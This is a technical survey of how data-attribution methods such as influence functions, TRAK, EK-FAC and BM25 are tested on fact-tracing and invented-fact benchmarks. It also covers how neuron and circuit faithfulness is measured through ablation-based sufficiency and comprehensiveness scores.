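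The sentences outside the removed set were not necessarily errors, since many contained related evidence, such as "the boy hurt his knee" for a question about "the boy hurt himself". Removing the whole group shows that its sentences mattered together, but not which of them mattered or how much. Sindlinger and colleagues scored a sample of 5 million sentences instead of the full corpus, and used one random seed for each amount of data. Their experiment tests whether influence scores identify the right kind of sentence. It doesn't compare predicted and measured effect sizes, as the LDS experiments do for much smaller training runs.

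## Do influence scores find the documents that taught the model?

Some tests of influence scores use facts or skills that the researcher can already trace to specific training documents. The researcher queries the model about each one, ranks the training documents by influence score and checks how many of the known sources appear near the top. One trained model is enough for hundreds of queries, but the researcher must have identified the sources correctly.

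### Recall and precision at k

Suppose ten training documents state that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, and a method ranks four of them in its top five. Precision at 5 is the share of listed documents that are known sources, here 4/5 or 0.8. Recall at 5 is the share of known sources that are listed, here 4/10 or 0.4. With ten sources, recall at 5 cannot exceed 0.5. When the list is as long as the number of known sources, precision and recall are equal, and a perfect ranking scores 1 on both.

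Some papers define "recall at k" as the share of queries with at least one source in the top k, which is much easier to score well on. Our list would score 1 by that definition.

### Fact tracing

In 2022, Akyürek and colleagues introduced a test of this kind for language models, called fact tracing. Each query is a fill-in-the-blank fact with a list of the training examples that state it. The version Yu and colleagues used has 31,479 queries and 1.56 million training examples, made from about 484,000 sentences. Akyürek and colleagues fine-tuned mT5, a multilingual Google model, on facts it did not already know. According to a summary by Sindlinger and colleagues, BM25 found the supporting examples better than TracIn or text embeddings did.

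Chang and colleagues found the same order in pretraining data, where BM25 beat TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact. But in their tail-patch test, TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the right answer more than sentences that state the fact did. Stating a fact is therefore different from making a model more likely to produce it, and a test that checks only for the first will count some influential passages as errors.

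The difficulty persists in larger models. Sindlinger and colleagues cite work by Ruis and colleagues, who applied EK-FAC to models with 7 and 35 billion parameters and found documents supporting the fact in the top 500 in only 30 to 55 percent of cases.

### Taking away the shared words

In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier fact-tracing tests favoured BM25 because the labelled documents share many words with the query. To reduce this overlap in their own test, they replaced names in the supporting documents with related but wrong ones, such as "Google" for "Microsoft". The table shows recall at 50.

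| Method | Pythia-1B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Hidden-state similarity | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| EK-FAC | 0.47 | 0.49 | Not run |

BM25 now came last on both small models. On the largest model, hidden-state similarity did as well as gradient cosine, and the dot product fell below BM25. So even here, gradients had no clear advantage over hidden-state similarity, which needs only a forward pass.

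Fact tracing is one of three tasks in the benchmark. In another, fewer than 100 unsafe examples are mixed into 10,000 harmless conversations, and each method has to rank the unsafe ones first. Jiao and colleagues scored the rankings by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 when every unsafe example comes before every safe one. For Llama 3.1 8B, hidden-state similarity scored 0.99 and gradient cosine 0.57. When the harmless data also included refusals of unsafe requests, these scores fell to 0.59 and 0.44. Refusals resemble the unsafe examples in topic and style, and both methods often failed to distinguish them. The score for WildGuard, a classifier built to detect unsafe text, fell only from 0.83 to 0.82.

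The remaining task is choosing training data that will improve a model. In pretraining a 1-billion-parameter model, every method beat random selection by about one point of average accuracy or less. A simple classifier that rates how educational a text is did slightly better than gradient cosine, using about a tenth of the computation. When Jiao and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model, examples chosen by gradient cosine gave slightly lower accuracy than random ones on all three test sets. They conclude that no method is best at everything. But this task has no known source, so a poor result is weak evidence about whether a method can find one.

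### Invented facts

If a test uses real facts, a pretrained model may have partly learned the answers before the experiment starts. Yu and colleagues avoided this by inventing the facts for their Controlled Attribution Benchmark (October 2026). They used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen3.5-4B on two kinds of knowledge.

The first kind is a function that always returns the same value. Its name and its value are new tokens, written here as f2 and v2. Each training document explains one function in 109 to 170 words, in the style of a tutorial, a test file or one of five other genres. The query is "The output of f2(67) is", and none of these documents contains that wording or that input.

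The second kind is a sorting rule. Suitcases might go to the Birch queue if they have a red strap and to the Cedar queue otherwise. The query describes a holdall or a valise with a combination of properties that never occurs in training, and the model must name the bag's queue.

Yu and colleagues then changed one property of the dataset at a time. Their main experiments use 50 facts, with up to 50 documents for each. They set k to the number of documents per fact, so a random ranking of the function documents has a recall of 2 percent at every size. In the last column, the dataset also includes one misleading document, a distractor, for every real one.

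| Method | 1 document per fact | 10 | 50 | 50, with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| TRAK, 4,000 numbers per gradient | 88% | 24% | 7% | 0% |
| TRAK, 126,976 numbers per gradient | 97% | 84% | 51% | 0% |
| EK-FAC | 70% | 67% | 45% | 18% |
| TrackStar | 22% | 15% | 14% | 3% |
| Gradient dot product | 1% | 12% | 11% | 1% |
| Hidden-state similarity | 9% | 11% | 7% | 0% |

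With five or more documents per fact and no distractors, the models answered every function query correctly, so they had clearly learned the facts. Yet most methods could not find the documents. TRAK and EK-FAC did well with one document per fact but got worse as the number of documents rose. Much of TRAK's decline comes from its small projection, as the second TRAK row shows. On the sorting rules, no gradient method had a recall above 32 percent at any size, while BM25 had 100 percent throughout.

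Yu and colleagues kept training at about 1,000 steps, so each fact came up about 200 times in every setting. Training used each document 200 times when there was one per fact, but only four times when there were 50. Each document therefore contributes less as the number of documents per fact grows, and any score for the effect of removing a single document should shrink too. The ranking can still be good as long as these scores stay above those of documents about other functions, which could not have taught the answer.

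The distractors are single lines such as "The output of g2(31) is v2". They copy the query's wording and have the same answer, but they describe another function. They may not be irrelevant, since they could teach the model that v2 is a likely way to end such a sentence. With five or more documents per fact, adding the distractors as a group lowered average accuracy from 100 percent to between 78 and 99 percent, but each one could still have a small effect on its own answer.

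### Why confident tokens lose their gradient

Yu and colleagues traced the misses to the loss. The usual loss on a token, −ln p, is known as cross-entropy. They compared it with the negative log-odds, −ln(p/(1 − p)). Both depend on the parameters only through p, so by the chain rule their gradients point in the same direction and differ only in length. The derivatives with respect to p are

cross-entropy: −1/p

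negative log-odds: −1/p − 1/(1 − p) = −1/(p(1 − p))

Dividing the first by the second gives 1 − p, so

gradient of cross-entropy = (1 − p) × gradient of negative log-odds

If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.99, the cross-entropy gradient is a hundredth the size of the log-odds gradient. At a probability of 0.5, it is half the size. The table shows both gradients with respect to the logits for a three-token vocabulary, with the correct token first.

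| Probabilities | Cross-entropy gradient | Negative log-odds gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99, 0.006, 0.004 | −0.01, 0.006, 0.004 | −1, 0.6, 0.4 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | −0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | −1, 0.6, 0.4 |

Under cross-entropy, the uncertain token counts fifty times as much as the confident one. In a document about f2, the confident token may well be v2, because the model has learned it. The uncertain tokens are more likely to be incidental choices of wording. The document's score then depends mostly on text unrelated to the query.

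### Log-odds and the highest-scoring tokens

A document's gradient is the sum of the gradients at its tokens, so its influence score splits into one score per token. These scores show where the document's score comes from, but they don't give the effect of deleting a token, because the activations at each position also carry information about earlier text. For one sorting-rule document, the names of items scored highest with cross-entropy, and the document ranked 1,499th of 1,500. With log-odds, the words for the two queues scored highest, and the document rose to 12th.

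Yu and colleagues also changed how the token scores combine, by averaging only each document's highest-scoring tokens. Suppose a relevant document has 240 tokens, of which ten score 1 and the rest score 0. Its average over all tokens is 0.04. A 12-token distractor with one token scoring 0.6 and the rest 0 averages 0.05, so it ranks higher. If we average only the top ten tokens in each, the relevant document scores 1 and the distractor 0.06.

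The next table gives recall for each change, averaged over different numbers of documents per fact.

| Method and task | Usual score | Top ten tokens | Log-odds | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product, functions | 7% | 12% | 99% | 100% |
| The same, with distractors | 0% | 14% | 5% | 99% |
| The same, sorting rules | 4% | 5% | 22% | 31% |
| EK-FAC, functions | 59% | 89% | 100% | 100% |
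| The same, with distractors | 6% | 87% | 18% | 100% |
| The same, sorting rules | 19% | 35% | 48% | 55% |
| TrackStar, functions | 14% | 22% | 91% | 96% |
| The same, with distractors | 3% | 5% | 18% | 13% |
| The same, sorting rules | 7% | 13% | 18% | 32% |

Log-odds alone nearly solves the function task when there are no distractors, but the gradient dot product needs both changes when distractors are added. TrackStar's performance doesn't recover, perhaps because it divides by the norm of each document's gradient, which may favour very short texts.

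TRAK already uses log-odds, but it also multiplies each document's score by 1 − p̄, which lowers the scores of well-predicted documents. This factor was about 0.008 for the real documents, which the models had memorised, and nearly 0.2 for the distractors, so TRAK ranked a distractor first for every query.

The factor 1 − p follows from the definition of the influence function, because a token that the model predicts well contributes little to the gradient of the training loss. A score without this factor no longer estimates the effect of removing the document, so it has to be justified by tests.

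These tests also suit the correction unusually well because the models trained on the same small set of documents many times. Pretraining usually repeats a document far less often, so its tokens may rarely reach a probability of 0.99 and the correction may matter less. The models in these tests also lost much general knowledge during training. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, fell from 50 percent to between 20 and 34 percent in the three models that Yu and colleagues checked. Someone also has to choose the number, here ten, without knowing the right answer, and a larger number worked better on the sorting rules.

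### Removing the top documents and retraining

To see whether log-odds helps outside invented facts, Yu and colleagues returned to the fact-tracing data. They fine-tuned a small mT5 model and picked 50 facts it had learned. According to the labels, 11,522 training examples state these facts. With each method, they chose 11,522 examples to remove, about 0.7 percent of the data, and retrained the model on the rest. They used eight random seeds for the gradient methods and three for BM25 and the labels. Models retrained on all the data got an average of 86 percent of the 50 facts right.

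| Who or what chose the examples | Share of labelled examples removed | Fall in accuracy on the 50 facts, points | Fall on other facts of the same kinds, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK, usual | 13% | 8 | 4 |
| TRAK, log-odds without 1 − p̄ | 24% | 40 | 12 |
| EK-FAC, usual | 17% | 30 | 11 |
| EK-FAC, log-odds and top ten tokens | 28% | 46 | 14 |
| Gradient dot product, usual | 8% | 7 | 3 |
| Gradient dot product, log-odds and top ten tokens | 18% | 23 | 8 |
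| BM25 | 76% | 15 | 2 |
| The labels | 100% | 9 | 1 |

Log-odds made every gradient method better at finding examples that the model needed. Averaging the top ten tokens made little further difference here.

The last row matters more for fact tracing as a whole, because removing every example labelled as a source lowered accuracy by only 9 points, while removing EK-FAC's choices, most of which had no such label, lowered it by 46. Yu and colleagues note that the gradient methods' lists include examples that teach the form of the answer to a whole type of question, such as where people were born. Removing these also lowers accuracy on other facts of the same type, though only about a third as much. The effect is therefore only partly specific to the 50 facts.

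### Corpora with and without a property

The labels in the fact-tracing data were a poor guide to what the model had learned from. The filtered-corpus experiment by Sindlinger and colleagues reduces this problem by using only queries that the full model answers correctly and that the model trained without the labelled sentences answers incorrectly. The table gives accuracy and precision at 10 for their largest models.

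| Property | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, filtered model | Queries used | Gradient cosine | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The boy hurt himself", not "herself" | 75% | 50% | 354 | 12% | 20% | 30% |
| "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | 86% | 54% | 33 | 35% | 45% | 51% |
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 98% | 91% | 69 | 77% | 78% | 86% |
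| "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | 59% | 45% | 191 | 37% | 15% | 50% |

The precision figures come from comparing the right and wrong versions of each query. Using the right version alone gives a similar ranking for "there" and the question word order, but a different ranking with much lower precision for "himself" and "anymore". Someone who wants to explain a single output has no wrong version to compare it with, so precision may be lower in practice than in the table.

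Many of the other sentences in K-FAC's top ten contained part of the pattern. For "anymore", some had a negative but no word like "anymore", and others had such a word but no negative. The hits were close to the query in wording. In the largest model, 96 percent of the hits for "himself" and "herself" contained the same pronoun as the query, and 99 percent of those for the question pattern contained the same question word. Influence functions may therefore depend on shared words more than their formula suggests.

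The labels contain errors too. Sindlinger and colleagues checked 100 candidate sentences by hand and found that their filter for the question pattern caught 62 percent of the real cases, and that 62 percent of the sentences it caught were real cases. A few sentences that count as misses are probably correct, and some hits are probably wrong.

For facts, Sindlinger and colleagues trained a model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. They counted a fact as known only if the model ranked the right answer first under three different wordings. Of the 3,221 facts whose two names appear together in at least ten sentences, the model knew 659. They then removed every sentence that contained both names of a known fact. If a name had fewer than 30,000 mentions, they also removed every sentence that contained it. A model trained on the remaining data still knew 398 of the 659 facts.

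On the other 261 facts, TrackStar had the best precision at 10, 26 percent. K-FAC did nearly as well. Only 19 percent of its top-ranked sentences contained both names, while 66 percent contained one. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these fragments to dividing by the length of the gradient. Others stated the right relation but for a different country, or contained "capital of" but neither name.

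Some of the 261 facts may have changed by chance, since there was only one training run for each condition. Another 158 facts changed in the opposite direction, from wrong in the full model to right in the filtered one. Not all of these changes are random, because removing sentences about Warsaw can make the model less likely to answer "Warsaw" to a question about the Czech Republic, which leaves "Prague" as its top answer. But if random changes are about equally common in both directions, the removed sentences didn't cause a large part of the 261 changes, and no method could have found the source of those. The same problem affects "himself" and "herself", where 354 queries changed in the expected direction and 103 in the other.

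### When the known source is missing from the list

When a method misses the labelled documents, it may have failed, or the model may have learned from documents that nobody labelled. Retraining without the labelled documents helps to tell which. If the behaviour disappears, the model needed those documents as a group, and a method that lists none of them has missed an important source of the behaviour. If the behaviour survives, other documents were enough to produce it, and the method's list could be right.

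For the invented functions, the first explanation is clearly correct. No other document states what f2 returns, and the missing documents moved to the top of the ranking when Yu and colleagues changed the loss. For the mT5 facts, the second explanation fits better, since the model could still produce most of them after every labelled example was removed from its training data. mT5 had already trained on a large amount of web text, so it may have needed fine-tuning mainly to learn how to answer.

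The grammar results fall in between. The model needed the labelled sentences for "himself" and "herself", but other sentences in K-FAC's top ten may have helped too. Testing this would require removing those as well and retraining, much as William Dai and colleagues did. Without such an experiment, "indirect evidence" is too easy an excuse, because a reader can find some link to the query in almost any sentence near the top of the ranking.

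Evidence on how much models learn indirectly is mixed. Sindlinger and colleagues cite Misra and Mahowald, who removed phrases like "a beautiful five days" from a training corpus and found that models still learned the pattern from related phrases. They also cite Oba and colleagues, who added invented words to the training data and found that models learned how to use a word from direct examples but not from indirect ones.

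### What BM25's strength shows

BM25 does well when the query and its source share rare words. The name f2 occurs only in documents about f2, so matching the name is enough to find them. It is still fair to criticize gradient methods for missing documents that a word search finds in seconds. Yu and colleagues needed about 39 hours on one GPU to compute EK-FAC and two simpler gradient scores for a single model with 5,000 documents.

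But this advantage depends on the wording. BM25 was perfect on "himself" and "herself", matched the best influence method on the question pattern, and did worse on the other two. On facts it also did worse when Sindlinger and colleagues subtracted the score for a wrong answer. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" differ only in the country, so the subtraction left BM25 searching for sentences about France, whether or not they mentioned Paris.

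In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) tested how well text matching works without easy clues. Their benchmark, FakeWiki, has 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles. They trained nine open models further on this material and asked five short questions about each article. Paraphrases in the collection also count as correct sources, but near-copies that lack the facts needed for the answer do not. Some versions of the questions hide the subject in a role-play or surround it with unrelated text.

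On FakeWiki, the best of 11 text-matching methods put at least one correct source in its top ten for 37 percent of responses on average. Combining text matching with the model's activations raised this to 42 percent. A ranker trained on the known sources of other articles reached 52 percent. That ranker learns to recognise which document supports an answer. The main comparison included no gradient-based influence scores. FakeWiki therefore tests whether a method can identify a source, not whether the document changed the model.

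BM25 can't show that either, because it doesn't use the model. It is a good first choice for finding where a fact is written down, but a worse guide to which data to remove. In the mT5 experiment, BM25's list contained 76 percent of the labelled examples and EK-FAC's best list contained 28 percent, but removing EK-FAC's list lowered accuracy three times as much.

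## How is the faithfulness of neuron scores tested?

The two main tests of a neuron ranking both use ablation. The sufficiency test ablates all neurons except the top-ranked ones, which should preserve the behaviour. The comprehensiveness test ablates only the top-ranked neurons, which should make the behaviour disappear.

Researchers first developed these tests for explanations that pick out words in a model's input. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark by DeYoung and colleagues, collects language tasks in which annotators have marked the text that supports each answer. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) describes ERASER's sufficiency score as the change in the model's confidence when it reads only the selected words, and its comprehensiveness score as the change when the model reads only the rest. A good explanation therefore has low sufficiency and high comprehensiveness. Papers on circuits usually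 measure how much of the behaviour remains instead, so a good circuit scores high when we keep it and low when we remove it.

### Scoring the outcome

A researcher can simply count the prompts on which the model still prefers the right answer. A finer measure is the share of the logit difference that remains, on a scale where 0 is the model with everything ablated and 1 is the full model:

share recovered = (m − m with everything ablated) / (m of the full model − m with everything ablated)

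Here m is the logit difference, averaged over the prompts. Arora and colleagues call this share faithfulness when we keep only the circuit, and completeness when we keep everything except the circuit. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Since "faithfulness" also has a broader meaning, we call their measure normalised faithfulness.

Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the full model, 0.5 with every neuron ablated, 3.3 with only the circuit's neurons left intact, and 1.2 with only the other neurons left intact.

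| Neurons left active | Logit difference | Share recovered | Right answer preferred? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4 | 1 | Yes |
| The circuit only | 3.3 | 2.8/3.5 = 0.8 | Yes |
| All except the circuit | 1.2 | 0.7/3.5 = 0.2 | Yes |
| None | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |

This circuit does well on both tests when we measure the share recovered. If we count answers instead, it passes the sufficiency test but fails the comprehensiveness test, because the model still prefers the right answer without it. Every circuit would get the same result here, since even the fully ablated model prefers the right answer. Counting answers is informative only if ablation can change the answer. Replacing all activations with those from a counterfactual prompt changes the answer to the counterfactual one. Arora, Acharya and colleagues found that under zero ablation, the fully ablated model still preferred the original answer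 about half the time, so they rescaled their scores.

Shilov and colleagues compare the model's whole predicted distribution, using KL divergence. To check that the test is meaningful for a given prompt, they also switch off all the MLP neurons in the layers that contain the group, except for 17 neurons that they treat as always on. If the prediction stays the same, those layers don't matter for the prompt, and any group of neurons in them would look sufficient. For the six neurons behind "an", they also compare the effect of removing the group with that of removing six random neurons.

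A circuit can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose the output is 1 if either of two neurons, a and b, is active. In the second row of the table, the output is 1 only if both are active.

| Rule | Keep only a | Remove only a | Verdict on a alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either neuron is enough | 1 | 1 | Sufficient, not comprehensive |
| Both neurons are needed | 0 | 0 | Comprehensive, not sufficient |

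The pair passes both tests under either rule, so using the two tests together shows when a circuit is missing a neuron.

Averaging faithfulness over circuits can hide errors that cancel out. If one circuit has a normalised faithfulness of 1.4 and another has 0.6, their average is a perfect 1.0. But with the numbers above, their logit differences would be 5.4 and 2.6, while the full model's is 4. A score above 1 means that ablation removed neurons that lowered the logit difference. Averaging each score's distance from 1 would give 0.4 and show the error. Errors on different prompts can also cancel out, because the formula averages the logit differences over a dataset before dividing.

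### One score for all circuit sizes

The share recovered depends on how many neurons we keep. *MIB* (2025), which introduces the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, therefore measures normalised faithfulness at many circuit sizes and plots it as a curve. The area under the curve is the integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR), for which higher is better. The area between the curve and a horizontal line at 1 is the integrated circuit–model distance (CMD), for which 0 is best. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) describes the curve as straight lines joining the measurements at ten sizes: 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 percent of the units.

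*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) recommends CPR for finding the parts of a model that make it do well at a task, and CMD for explaining all its behaviour on that task, including unwanted behaviour. CMD has a weakness when a method ranks units by absolute score. The method then puts strongly harmful units near the top, so its small circuits recover little of the logit difference and its CMD is poor, even though it identified those units correctly.

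Arora, Acharya and colleagues point out two flaws in CPR. First, the logit difference has no upper limit, so circuits that score far above 1 can make up for others that score far below it. Second, the area uses a linear scale for circuit size, so large circuits dominate. Half of the scale covers circuits with 50 to 100 percent of the units, and less than a hundredth covers circuits with under 1 percent, the size researchers hope to find.

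They propose another measure, compactness, that addresses both flaws. At each size, they take the share of prompts on which the original answer still has a higher logit than the counterfactual one. They average this share, which can't exceed 1, over a logarithmic scale of sizes, so that going from 0.1 to 1 percent counts as much as going from 10 to 100 percent.

In the next table, we apply all three measures to invented curves. We count the answer as lost when the share recovered is 0 and as kept when it is 1 or more.

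| Share recovered at each size | CPR | CMD | Compactness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 at every size | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0 up to 10%, then 2 at 20%, 3 at 50% and 1 at 100% | 1.85 | 1.15 | 0.28 |
| 0 up to 50%, then 1 at 100% | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.05 |

The ranking that needs a fifth of the model and then exaggerates its behaviour scores almost twice as high on CPR as the perfect ranking. The last row shows roughly how a random ranking scores, since a random half of the model usually can't do the task and the whole model always can. Reported values for random rankings are about 0.25 for CPR and 0.74 for CMD. Their reported compactness is 0.02 to 0.03, lower than in the table, probably because the tests included even smaller circuits.

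Arora, Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that compactness can't detect a neuron that weakens the answer without changing it, while the logit difference can.

### About 200 neurons for subject–verb agreement

Arora and colleagues tested how small a sufficient and comprehensive circuit can be. They used the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and four kinds of sentence opening. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". For each kind, they ranked units on 300 pairs of singular and plural sentences, then tested the top-ranked units on 40 other pairs. They measured normalised faithfulness and completeness under mean ablation.

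These tests produced the hundredfold gap in circuit size between neurons and MLP output coordinates when units were ranked by integrated gradients. The gap may be because neuron scores were more spread out, with more extreme values, so fewer top-ranked units were needed for the same total effect. The highest-scoring neurons were also distributed fairly evenly across the model's layers, while the highest-scoring output coordinates were mostly in the last two layers.

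Neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than features from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that rewrites a layer's activations as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers built them expecting these features to be easier to interpret than neurons. When Arora and colleagues ranked the neurons with RelP instead of integrated gradients, the gap closed, and about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect scores on both tests. RelP did better than integrated gradients in almost every comparison. With autoencoder features, it improved the results only slightly for MLP outputs and not at all for the residual stream.

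The comparison was set up somewhat in the autoencoders' favor. Unlike neurons, their features don't reproduce the original activations exactly, and the circuits could include the leftover error as a single unit. That unit can carry a lot of unexplained information.

Arora and colleagues repeated the test by scoring neurons without counterfactual sentences, by using zero ablation in that setting, and by switching to two Gemma 2 models from Google. In each case, neurons still gave much smaller circuits than MLP outputs. In the Gemma models, neurons came close to autoencoder features but didn't clearly match them.

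The tests ablated only MLP neurons, and every attention head still worked normally, so the result doesn't show that 200 neurons can choose a verb by themselves. The test sentences also followed the same templates as the sentences used to rank the neurons.

### Matryoshka Attribution's benchmark results

Matryoshka Attribution, which learns one ranking by training masks at many circuit sizes, leads the benchmark's public leaderboard. Arora, Acharya and colleagues report an average CPR of 5.6 on the benchmark's hidden test set, compared with 1.95 for the next entry. The benchmark pairs four models with tasks such as choosing the right name, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, for 12 combinations in total. The leading entry ranked the connections between attention heads and whole MLP blocks.

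When the units were the heads and blocks themselves, the method's average CPR on the public test set was 2.06. The best older mask-learning methods reached about 1.85, while integrated gradients with ten steps reached 1.29 and random rankings 0.27.

Arora, Acharya and colleagues tested scores for individual neurons in Llama 3.1 8B on four agreement tasks and four arithmetic tasks. The table shows averages over the eight tasks.

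| Method | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka Attribution | 6.22 | 0.56 |
| The same, with small budgets drawn more often | 3.90 | 0.62 |
| Differentiable binary masking | 4.76 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.47 | 0.60 |
| Activation times gradient | 1.49 | 0.48 |
| Random ranking | 0.25 | 0.02 |

Matryoshka Attribution has a large lead in CPR but not in compactness, where integrated gradients do slightly better than its standard version and almost as well as the version that favours small budgets. The same is true of connections. On the benchmark's validation data, Matryoshka Attribution had a CPR of 6.59 and a compactness of 0.83, while integrated gradients had 1.56 and 0.93.

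A CPR above 6 means that the circuits, averaged over sizes, recovered more than six times the full model's logit difference. They include neurons that support the answer and leave out ones that oppose it. These circuits are useful for finding what promotes an answer, but they don't reproduce the model's normal behaviour.

An experiment with different training objectives supports this reading. With heads and blocks as units, the method had an average CPR of 1.67 when the objective allowed it to increase the logit difference as much as possible. Training it to minimise CMD, which rewards matching the full model, lowered its CPR to 0.96, below the 1.17 of integrated gradients. Compactness was 0.52 under both objectives. Much of the method's advantage in CPR therefore comes from rewarding an exaggerated logit difference, and a method that imitated the model perfectly would rank low on the leaderboard.

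The training objective also affects which test a ranking does better on. By default, the method learns with the low-ranked units replaced, as in the test of sufficiency. Arora, Acharya and colleagues also trained it with the top-ranked units replaced, as in the test of comprehensiveness. Each version did better on the test that matched its training, so there may be no single best order of importance.

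Comparisons between older methods also vary from test to test. RelP beat integrated gradients on neurons in the agreement task, and its CMD was among the best when Arora and colleagues ranked connections in Llama 3.1 8B. But when the units were heads and blocks, RelP's average CPR was about 0.73, well below the 1.29 of integrated gradients.

### How the choice of ablation affects the result

Ablation puts a model in unusual states, which can distort a test of faithfulness. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows an extreme case with input words. Its method detects when words are missing from a text and changes the model's output only then. On one ERASER dataset, this raised the comprehensiveness of randomly chosen words from 0.05 to 0.65, while the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, stayed at 58.2 on complete texts. Ordinary language models have no such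 detector, but ablating most of their neurons at once is at least as unusual as deleting words.

Zero and mean ablation often give similar results. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares them on circuits of neurons in several models. The drops in accuracy under the two methods correlated at between 0.80 and 0.98. Circuits found with integrated gradients had an average necessity of 0.49 under both, while circuits found with RelP had 0.50 under zero ablation and 0.45 under mean ablation. The largest differences were in two versions of Llama 3.2 3B, where RelP's circuits had necessities of 0.49 and 0.48 under zero ablation but 0.36 and 0.39 under mean ablation.

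When Arora, Acharya and colleagues compared methods, switching from counterfactual replacement to zero ablation had a larger effect on the results. Matryoshka Attribution did well under both, but gradient methods that were strong under replacement did much worse under zero ablation.

An older debate about GPT-2 small shows how many such choices there are. The original study of the circuit that completes sentences like "John gave a book to" reported that it recovered 87 percent of the logit difference. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) re-examines this figure by varying three choices:

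- **Replacement values.** Activations from other prompts gave systematically lower scores than averages. Scores under mean ablation also rose with the number of prompts in the average.
- **Components or connections.** Ablating a component changes its output to every later part of the model, while ablating a connection changes only what one later part receives.
- **Token positions.** A researcher can keep a component active everywhere, or only at the positions where the circuit is supposed to use it.

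The original 87 percent came from ablating whole components at specific positions. Ablating connections at specific positions, which best matches the original hypothesis about how the circuit works, gave a median well over 100 percent. A researcher who had started with that test might have found a different circuit. Whether positions are treated separately also matters for neurons, since a circuit that pools positions can contain activity that a circuit of neuron–position pairs would leave out.

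Faithfulness scores also depend on which components stay active throughout the test. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested neurons from layer 16 onwards in Llama 3 8B and left all the attention heads and earlier layers intact. But they defined a score of 0 by a model with all heads and neurons ablated, so even a circuit with none of the tested neurons could score well above 0. This makes their comparison with random neurons essential. Keeping the chosen neurons preserved arithmetic much better than keeping random sets of the same size, and removing the chosen neurons did far more damage.

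Yao and colleagues avoided this problem by using the relevant attention heads without any neurons as the baseline. They then measured how much of the gain from adding 1,024 neurons came from the top 16 alone. This share was low early in the model's training and high near the end, so a circuit size that is adequate for one checkpoint can be far too small for another.

### Circuits that fail on other data

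A high score on one dataset doesn't show that the model uses a single mechanism for it. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, looked for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B for two unrelated tasks, addition and entity binding. In entity binding, a prompt lists which object is in which box, and the model has to name the object in one of them. Each circuit kept the top 5 percent of connections between attention heads and MLP blocks. The table gives normalised faithfulness on new examples.

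| Data used to find the circuit | On addition | On entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit for each separate task fails on the other task's data, but the circuit from the mixed data does well on both tasks. It mostly combines the other two circuits, since only 2 percent of its connections appear in neither. The sufficiency test can't detect such a mixture, because a circuit that contains both mechanisms preserves both behaviours.

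Mixtures can also occur within what we would call one task. Rai and colleagues made 32 variants of four tasks by changing the wording, difficulty or subject matter, then tested 136 pairs of variants across three models. After allowing for noise, each circuit worked on the other variant's data in only 43 pairs, while only one of the two did in 86 pairs and neither did in 7. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for recalling the first object in a list scored 0.93 on that task but only 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object.

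To address this, they group examples with similar attribution scores before averaging, and find a separate circuit for each group. Their experiments didn't rank individual neurons, but most neuron rankings also average scores over a dataset, so these rankings could mix mechanisms in the same way.

Some neurons do remain important when the same task is written in a different format. Naganna and colleagues ranked neurons separately for arithmetic written as symbols, as Python code and as word problems, then kept the neurons that ranked highly in all three. For addition and subtraction, about 100 to 500 of these neurons per layer were enough for the model to come close to full performance in every format. The researchers then took problems that the model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run to the failed one. When the failed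 prompt used symbols, copying the activations of about 50 shared neurons per layer corrected more than 97 percent of addition and subtraction errors, while copying those of random neurons corrected almost none. All the tests involved single-token answers.

### Why an important neuron can look unimportant

Other parts of a model can compensate when a researcher ablates a component. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that, on factual questions, removing one attention layer increased the effect of another. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extended the finding to single attention heads and ordinary pretraining text. It tested each head on the 2 percent of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Compensation occurred in many later layers of several models, but it was incomplete and varied from head to head.

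Part of the compensation comes from normalisation, which divides the residual stream by its size. Removing a component can shrink the stream, and the division then enlarges everything else. Another part of the compensation comes from a small number of neurons that respond to the change.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) suggests instead that a component that seems to take over after an ablation may have been opposing the ablated component all along, and that this opposition is no longer needed once the ablated component is gone. In the name-completion task, all seven of the studied attention heads that followed the predicted pattern were opposing components of this kind.

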